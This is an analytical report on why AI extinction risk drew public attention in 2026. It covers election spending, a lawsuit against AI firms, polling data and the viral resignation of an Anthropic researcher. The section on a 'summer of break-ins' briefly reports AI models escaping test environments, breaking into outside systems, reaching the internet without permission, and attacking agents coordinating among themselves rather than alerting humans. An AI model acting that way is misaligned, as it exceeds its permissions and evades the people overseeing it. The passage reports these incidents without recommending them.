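The American elections of 2026 were the first in which both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent heavily. They spent most on a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety bill, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he has reason to think so, but if he is right, the industry's donors helped to publicise the case for the regulation they opposed.

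Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina's Senate race. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that industry groups had failed while safety groups "won big". His publication, Transformer, discloses in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that it is a project of the Tarbell Center and that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Hashim also wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

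The successful side, which favoured stricter rules, spent $44.4 million by Gage's count, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. Some of the $44.4 million came from two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, that mainly object to who controls AI rather than to the risk of extinction. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost. But most were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

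Public First's results offer a rough test of whether its money decided races, because it backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, but its Republicans mostly lost, and they should have done better if the money had been decisive. Overall win rates are even less informative, because groups can raise them by backing candidates who are bound to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that a cryptocurrency network that boasted of picking winners in 86 of 93 races had picked them in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

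In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the subject and might have preferred a stronger result. The poll also combined AI with data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence of how many people had extinction in mind.

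### The executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

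The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta base much of their case on statements by the companies' own leaders. They quote Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when that report appeared.

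Campaigners did not have to pay anyone to write these lines. A donor's money can hire lawyers and publicise a quotation, but a warning from the head of an AI company has a credibility that would be hard for a campaign group to get with money. Anyone who thinks such warnings are good for business should also consider that the lawsuit gives executives a reason to keep quiet. The plaintiffs did not lead with extinction, however. The full headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks.

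### Fake accounts

Someone could also use fake accounts to try to make a subject look popular. In late August 2026, X said it had found a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts, around 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. Those posts were about data centres, electricity prices and strain on the power grid, not extinction.

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. Far more people heard about the network through X's announcement, which drew 3.2 million views, than saw its posts.

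This is common with such networks. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, describes six that targeted the 2022 American elections and produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. DiResta, who used to investigate these operations at Stanford, warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact. Linvill's 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200, so he may have missed some that did better. But even a widely read post about electricity bills would not be evidence that fake accounts had spread fear of extinction.

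## Does attention change what the public believes?

There is only modest evidence that attention to AI extinction changes what the public believes. Headlines about catastrophe make people more concerned about it, at least in the short term. But in American polls that concern fell after the spring of 2023, and by mid-2025 it was still slightly below where it had started. Americans have become much more negative about AI in general, but a large part of that change came while extinction was mostly out of the news.

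### The same question over two years

Small changes in wording can produce large changes in poll answers, so it is safest to compare polls that asked the same question. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, the total was 43%. A year later it was 36%, in a survey with nearly identical wording reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

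| Fieldwork | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Attention at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Wave, just after the pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Just after the Bletchley summit |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | Lull |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% | Lull |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Perhaps a small recovery |

The ten-point fall is too big to be chance. The later six-point rise is less certain, because a poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of about four points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly six.

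Concern was therefore highest when the subject was in the news and lowest during the lull, as one would expect if attention affects belief. But the changes were small compared with the swings in attention. The extinction statement came out between the first two polls, and concern was no higher six months after it than two months before. The polls began after ChatGPT's release, so they would have missed any jump in concern that it caused.

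The rise in 2025 may have had little to do with extinction in particular. Between March and June, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology and lost creativity also rose five points each. From December 2024 to June 2025, the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47%. People seem to have become more negative about AI as a whole, and people who think worse of AI will probably give gloomier answers to almost any question about it.

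### What the September polls can show

Pollsters rushed to ask about extinction in September 2026. The largest figure came on 30 September from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The total of 73% is 30 points above YouGov's 43% from the previous year, but Quinnipiac's question set a lower bar, because AI could threaten human survival without ending the human race, which is what YouGov asked about. Some of the difference may be a real increase in concern, but the two polls can't show how much.

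A *Politico* poll conducted on 13 to 15 September has the same problem. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 adults surveyed thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That adds up to 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, as Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported. His headline goes further than the poll, since someone who sees a moderate risk need not be terrified. (The polling firm, Public First of London, shares its name with the American political network that Anthropic helped to fund.)

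The answers a poll offers affect its result as much as the question does, so a campaigner for a ban and an opponent of one could each cite a poll from the same month. *Politico*'s pollster asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it for its benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

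Two polls with nearly identical results don't reliably show whether September changed public opinion. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 63% held that view in February 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in October. The polls are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the October poll gave an opinion. The published figures suggest no change, but among respondents with an opinion, Pew's figure would be 75%, which would suggest a fall of 11 points.

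Quinnipiac did repeat one question that provides a useful baseline, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after the heaviest coverage of AI extinction to date, the figure was 53%. The sharp rise therefore came before extinction was widely discussed, and the figure changed little afterward.

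A warning about extinction might not affect what people expect from AI in their daily lives, so the result doesn't show that the September coverage left beliefs about extinction unchanged. It is, however, evidence against the idea that such coverage turned Americans against AI. Polls also differ on how Americans' general opinion of AI has changed. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, whereas YouGov's respondents grew more negative in the first half of 2025.

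### Worry that appears when people are asked

A poll about extinction brings up the subject, so someone who has not thought about it for months may still say they are somewhat concerned, because it would be odd to be unconcerned about the end of the human race. In one YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same about an alien invasion, and probably few of them worry much about aliens.

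Far fewer people name AI as an extinction risk when the survey question doesn't mention it. In April 2023, 46% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 12% of the Americans in Otto's small survey named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction.

The gap also appears outside the United States. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health as a problem. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Both results can be accurate, because a person may think a danger is real and still rarely think about it. Politicians mostly hear about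 the problems voters raise without prompting.

In two surveys, people more familiar with AI were more concerned about it. In the YouGov poll that included aliens, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. These results count against the "tech panic" theory, in which familiarity makes people less worried. But frequent users may be younger or read more news about AI, so using a chatbot may not be what worries them.

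### Do doom stories distract from present harms?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does is partly about audiences, and researchers can test that part. Hoes and Gilardi did so in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

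*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, describes a study in which participants read different sets of news headlines. Some read about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about both kinds of risk. If stories about catastrophic risk are a distraction, people who have just read them should care less about biased software and lost jobs than people who have not.

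Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. Increasing worry about one danger does not seem to reduce worry about another.

These experiments are the best evidence available on the question because participants were randomly assigned what to read. In ordinary life, people who read about extinction may already differ from those who read about bias. But the experiments tested a single exposure, while the public gets its news over months, from many outlets, along with replies from critics. The headlines might have had a stronger effect than they would in ordinary life because participants answered soon after reading them, or a weaker one because nobody repeated the message. A single session also would not show whether one worry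 slowly displaces another.

Polls offer rough evidence that fear of extinction has not been slowly pushing out other worries about AI. At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told them that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

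However, survey respondents can give several dangers the highest rating, while voters, editors and legislators have to choose which to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi's results are strong evidence against the claim that doom stories make the public stop caring about present harms, but they don't show whether editors and legislators spend less time on those harms.

### Which messages move people?

People can become more concerned about AI without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

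They give three reasons. Reminders of death make people anxious, and people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging to what they already believe. Most people also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people remember and care about things they can connect to their own lives, and parents can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

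The test compared how well the messages performed but did not examine why. Nuclear war is a problem for the proposed explanations, because it is also deadly and abstract, yet it produced one of the largest protest movements of the twentieth century. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did influence the public. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the obstacle is a lack of examples, and examples can appear. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after the message test, was far less destructive than Hiroshima, but it gave people an actual event to picture.

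Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no reason to belittle it, though they have a communication strategy to promote. Their results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline about extinction can make readers more worried about extinction and still persuade fewer of them to write to a politician than a story about jobs would. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that a very bold message can catch the public's attention before people dismiss it. A message that fails to mobilise people could therefore still draw an enormous audience.

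### Believing leaders whom few people trust

The heads of AI companies are among the best-known people warning about extinction, but most Americans have little or no trust in them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none. Yet about half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll thought that leaders who warn that AI could kill everyone believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important.

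These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because people may think that an executive is honestly frightened and also that he is the wrong person to be in charge. A frightened executive who keeps building the technology might seem less trustworthy than one who sees no danger. Experiments on persuasion suggest that distrusted speakers can still convince people when they seem to argue against their own interests.

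The commercial hype explanation is therefore familiar to the public, but most people do not accept it. Their opinions are not evidence about the executives' real motives, which they had no special way of knowing. If the warnings were meant to make the public like AI more, they have not worked, since more than half of Americans expect AI to do them more harm than good. The warnings could still have impressed investors, who were not the group polled.

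### Why did liberals and conservatives diverge?

Between 2023 and 2026, American liberals became more worried that AI could end humanity, but conservatives' concern barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, and the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Liberals made up about 27% of the adults in a CBS News/YouGov (2026) survey that May, so if nobody else had changed their minds, their 19-point increase would have raised concern among all Americans by only about five points.

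Coxon's resignation may not explain the liberals' change of mind, because YouGov's comparison covers three years and other evidence suggests that politics had begun to affect opinion before September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a shift along party lines between late 2024 and August 2026. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

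Both groups lived through the same product launches, resignations and break-ins, so attention alone does not explain why only one became more worried. One possible reason is that people take cues from politicians they support. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that opinion divides along party lines when leaders do, and divides most among people who follow politics closely. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed slowing AI down. Among conservatives who hear both Coxon and Trump, Coxon's warning may raise worry about as much as Trump's reassurance lowers it, which would keep their overall level of worry flat.

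Trust in whoever is in charge could produce the same pattern without anyone copying a politician's opinion. Liberals may have thought AI was safer when Joe Biden's administration oversaw it and more dangerous under Trump. In the October poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. YouGov found that Democrats are also more likely than Republicans (46% to 37%) to worry that some form of technology will end the human race, so their concern about AI may partly reflect a broader view of technology.

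The two groups may also have seen different news, though the available counts don't indicate that conservatives saw less about extinction. Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones, but their counts stop in October 2024. The membership of the group calling itself liberal also changed between 2023 and 2026, so only a survey that re-interviewed the same people could show how many had changed their minds.

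How divided Americans seem by party over AI risk depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans surveyed on 18 to 21 September called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. In the *Politico* poll, the gap was ten points, with 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The 17% who thought it almost certain were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 different concerns and found that political alignment had no significant effect on how worried they were about AI overall.

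Trump's reassurances have not persuaded all his voters. In the *Politico* poll, 44% of them wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue it. Few Americans in the October poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so many voters may not yet have known which view their party favored.

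## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach so many people?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of seven posts on X. He revealed almost nothing new, but within two days X had displayed the first post more than 150 million times, and senators, television presenters and the singer Sheryl Crow were talking about it. Supporters of nearly every explanation for attention to AI extinction can cite the episode, because so many of the possible causes were present that week.

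### The week of the resignation

Coxon's warning followed others from much more senior people. The week before, Sam Altman told G20 officials that some things would "go very wrong with cybersecurity" unless people acted urgently. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post supporting a coordinated slowdown. The Wall Street Journal mentioned both in its article about Coxon, which To Vima republished.

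Coxon was a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He gave the Journal an exclusive interview before he posted anything. He described colleagues using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and said AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), the Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

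In the first post Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Some of those people agreed the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

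By Wednesday evening the story had spread beyond the technology press. PBS News Hour opened with it and interviewed the Journal's reporter. Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon for CNN, and the celebrity news site TMZ covered that interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). Coxon also had a new Wikipedia article.

Politicians responded almost as quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", Lichtenberg reports. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Abdul El-Sayed, a US Senate candidate in Michigan, said that most "tech geeks" don't resign because their work could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

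Senator Bernie Sanders also cited the warnings, but he was already working on a bill to ban superintelligence when Coxon resigned, so Coxon gave him a new argument for the bill rather than the idea for it. The Journal reported that he had introduced it the previous week, while the Associated Press reported that he would introduce it soon (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing the pace of AI. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. As paddo points out, the two men agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that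 pacing development did not mean halting training.

### What the view counts measure

X's counter for the first post had passed 115 million views by Wednesday evening, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and 150 million by Thursday afternoon, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026), published on Saturday, includes a copy of the post showing 167 million. On Sunday morning paddo saw 169 million. About two-thirds of those views came in the first day, and only about 2 million between the last two readings.

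View counts measure how many times a post was displayed, not how many people saw it. But Huamani reported that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and the Associated Press supplies stories to newsrooms around the world.

Most of these displays did not include the sentence about AI killing everyone, which was in the third post. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published on 10 September, includes a copy of that post showing 24.1 million views, about a sixth of the first post's total that day. People who saw only the first post read about superintelligence and irresponsible companies, though many of them will have seen the word "extinction" in the headlines that followed.

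The view counts for earlier resignations are less reliable. Lichtenberg is the source for both Jan Leike's 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's one million, but he gives the period covered only for Sharma's. According to a note under his article, Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and an editor verified the information.

Leike's warning was also a thread, and the line Lichtenberg quotes, about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", came near the end. If that post is the one with 6.1 million views, it is fairer to compare it with Coxon's third post, which had about four times as many, than with Coxon's first, which had about 27 times as many.

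### Three different warnings

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Both men accused an employer of neglecting safety, but the details differ. Sharma's warning was even less like Coxon's. He wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* calls his letter cryptic and notes that he was proud of his work at the company. The Journal says he left to study poetry. These details would have made it hard for an editor to turn his resignation into a story about AI and human extinction.

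| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence | Safeguards researcher at Anthropic | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Complaint | Safety came second to products | Several crises, including AI | A race to superintelligence that could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Colleagues' public response | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | Little, according to paddo | Senior safety staff agreed that AI could kill everyone |
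| AI break-ins in the news | No | No | Yes |
| American opposition to data centres | Hardly measured | Becoming a majority | Large majority |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 150 million in two days |

Seniority is the only difference that should have favoured the earlier warnings. Leike had run a team devoted to the problem, while Coxon did not work on safety.

### The press and the platform

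Unlike many people who resign on social media, Coxon had already given a respected newspaper an exclusive interview. Its story was written before his thread appeared, so other newsrooms had something to follow immediately. paddo regards such an arrangement as normal practice for anyone leaving with a message. The exclusive probably helps to explain the speed of the coverage, but companies and charities often arrange exclusives, and hardly any produce a week of headlines.

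Coxon may also have had professional help with publicity. On 24 September, Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources in reporting that a public relations firm with several prominent AI safety clients had been booking his interviews, although he had said he was not working with outside organisations. The claim appears in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a forum repost by SmokingJoe (2026). Unnamed sources are weak evidence, but if the report is right, campaigners helped keep Coxon on television. That still would not explain why so many people shared his post.

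Once the post was famous, the reaction to it also became news. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes the staff as "gobsmacked" by the reaction to something that was not "breaking news". Critics added to the coverage too. A week after the resignation, Hamiel (2026) called Coxon's claim preposterous in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, and said he hadn't wanted to write about it but that the story "isn't dying". This looks like an availability cascade, since each article, including the hostile ones, reminded readers of the claim again.

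In *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill explains the mood with an unflattering story about himself. As students, he and some friends ran into a university computer room and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed and pulled cables out of computers that were already off. The comparison fits the way alarm spreads among people who can't check a claim for themselves. It fits less well with how the alarm began, because Cantrill and his friends knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and the colleagues who backed him seem to have meant what they wrote.

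It is harder to tell what X's ranking contributed. By the Saturday the first post had 162,000 reposts and 19,600 replies, a smaller share of replies than one would expect if it had spread mainly because people wanted to argue with it. Viewers also reposted Coxon's post less often than Sharma's, at a rate of about one repost for every 1,000 views compared with about one for every 200. Some drop in that rate is normal, because posts that spread beyond an interested circle usually reach many people who don't care. Still, the figures suggest that Coxon's reach depended heavily on how many views each repost led to, and therefore on X's ranking and on who was sharing.

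### Was it marketing?

Some people found the timing suspicious. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observed that existential risk was back in the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of around $2 trillion.

Coxon had little to gain from that sale. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' equity only starts to vest after six. (The headline on Huamani's article wrongly puts him at the lab for three years, most of which he spent at OpenAI.) By leaving two months early, he gave up a stake in one of the world's most valuable companies, which makes it easier to believe he was sincere. Forlini found his posts otherwise vague but gave him credit for that sacrifice.

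However, Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If warnings of extinction raise the value of AI companies, he could still profit. But he had called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested that governments might have to stop it from improving its models, which would be unlikely to raise its share price. Fame is a more plausible reward. He told Wired that he might go into "independent commentary", and he probably had more offers after that week than before it.

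The marketing explanation could apply to Anthropic instead, since its staff and chief executive endorsed the warning. Hubinger and Marks may well have held shares. But weeks before investors had to decide whether to buy, they told the public that their company had no reliable way to control what it was building. Amodei's agreement doesn't explain the size of the audience, because the first post already had some 167 million views when he spoke to CNN. He may have made good use of the attention it had already attracted.

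### Colleagues who agreed

According to paddo, the resignation reached so many people because of the replies. In paddo's account, safety researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years while their former colleagues stayed silent. This time, people who still worked at the company confirmed the story, and one of them attached a number to it. The critic Cal Newport writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he had heard claims like Coxon's since 2023 and found the colleagues' responses more shocking than the resignation.

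Their agreement mattered because Coxon's most quoted claim was about what AI researchers believe, and Anthropic's researchers could confirm that immediately by saying so. Coxon offered no documents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had disclosed no private information about either company's practices. Coxon had also told the Journal that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest.

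paddo's version needs some correction, though. It counts Pachocki among the people who confirmed Coxon's account, but the words it quotes come from the blog post that Pachocki had published two days earlier. Leike did not meet complete silence either. Altman replied publicly in 2024 that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That was a much milder admission than Hubinger's, but it came from the head of the company, and it did not turn Leike's thread into world news.

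Other researchers' agreement may have helped the post spread, but some of them probably spoke up because it was already getting attention. Hubinger replied on the first night, early enough to have helped. But a researcher is more likely to comment on a colleague's post if many people are already reading it, and Zeteo lists several others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI who spoke up after Coxon did.

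### A summer of break-ins

When Wired asked Coxon why his statements had drawn so much attention, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent cases of AI models escaping from test environments.

OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Meta had reported a model that reached the internet without permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Journalists used these incidents to make the warning concrete. In KLCC's (2026) public radio coverage of the resignation, the reporter described how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked among themselves instead of alerting a human. Forlini and her editor also thought the incident had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue.

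Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to similar incidents, so the incidents may well explain part of the difference. Coxon's opinion adds only a little support for this explanation. He knew why he had resigned, but he knew no more than anyone else about why strangers were sharing his post.

### Anger about data centres

Lichtenberg puts more weight on a change in the audience. When Leike resigned in 2024, few pollsters were asking Americans about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In February and March 2026, three polling and tracking efforts found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before the September 2026 resignation, 64% said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found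 that at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby.

In the first three months of 2026, well before Coxon posted, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, together worth roughly $130 billion. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both courted the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

People worried about their electricity bills may have shared a post about superintelligence because they already distrusted AI companies and were pleased to see an insider call those companies irresponsible. The first post, which spread furthest, was an accusation against two companies. Politicians also had a reason to join in, because AI was already an issue in the November elections. But the polls Lichtenberg cites were about data centres and bills. They don't show that opponents of data centres were the people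 sharing the thread, and American opinion can't explain the interest in Britain.

The employees' letter of July 2026 is a problem for both this explanation and the one based on break-ins. It came after the Hugging Face attack and after most Americans had turned against data centres, and people far more senior than Coxon signed it, yet it had far less effect than he did. The blog post by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is an even closer comparison because it came out in the same week and addressed the same public.

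Coxon's resignation may have reached so many people partly because of the form his warning took. He was one named man giving up his job, and he used words that anybody could understand. The letter was a cautious request to the government, and Pachocki wrote about "extreme caution". This difference again suggests news values as an explanation, though only for a public that the summer's events had made readier to listen.

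### After the first week

Traffic to the post collapsed within five days, but discussion of AI existential risk lasted longer. Pollsters were still asking about human survival at the end of September, and the subject came up in politics through the autumn. Politico published Anthropic's draft AI bill in October, and four nonprofits used executives' warnings in their lawsuit against AI companies in November. Nobody seems to have published counts of searches or news articles for October to December to compare with September's, so it is unclear how far public interest had fallen by the end of the year.

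It is also unclear how much of the political activity Coxon caused. Sanders already had his bill, and the lawyers could quote statements that executives had been making since 2015. The clearest immediate effects were on what people were willing to say. A Republican senator called the risk frightening, and Amodei, who had been milder in public than his own researchers, said on television that "we need to slow down". The Trump administration did not obviously change its position. In the week before the resignation, it had won every G20 member's support for guidelines that favour light regulation, and the president was still talking mainly about beating China.

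### What can one case show?

Advantages can multiply, though commentators tend to look for the single thing that made Coxon different. If an explicit claim about extinction, agreement from colleagues and a recent break-in each tripled the audience for a resignation post, together they would make it 27 times as large. That is the whole gap between Leike's 6.1 million views and Coxon's first post. With any one of the three missing, the post would still have had about 56 million views, so each would look dispensable. The tripling is invented, and nobody could estimate the real effects from only three resignations, because almost everything in the table changed at once.

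Luck may also have contributed. Lichtenberg notes that a post can spread widely because of when an algorithm picks it up or who happens to share it first, much as chance helped to pick the hits in the experiment with unknown songs. He counts at least five notable resignations or joint warnings from frontier labs since 2023. If each had a one-in-ten chance of spreading widely for reasons nobody could have foreseen, there was about a 41% chance that at least one would, and journalists would then have written articles explaining why it had to be that one.

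The case is more useful as evidence against sweeping claims. A warning can evidently reach an enormous audience even if its author is not famous, reveals nothing new and does not stand to make money from the company's shares. The lack of a financial stake weakens the claim that talk of extinction spreads only when it serves the industry. The muted response to the July letter also makes it hard to argue that the public listens whenever enough experts are worried.

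## What evidence would separate the explanations?

Media amplification, commercial hype, expert alarm, rapid change and campaigning could each have produced a surge of attention in September 2026, so the surge alone does little to distinguish them. They differ more in what should come before a surge and what should happen when coverage, money or AI progress slows down. Most of the evidence so far comes from a few famous episodes that people explained afterwards. Better tests exist, and researchers have already used several of them on other subjects.

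### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should come first | Who should speak | What a slowdown should do | What would count against it |
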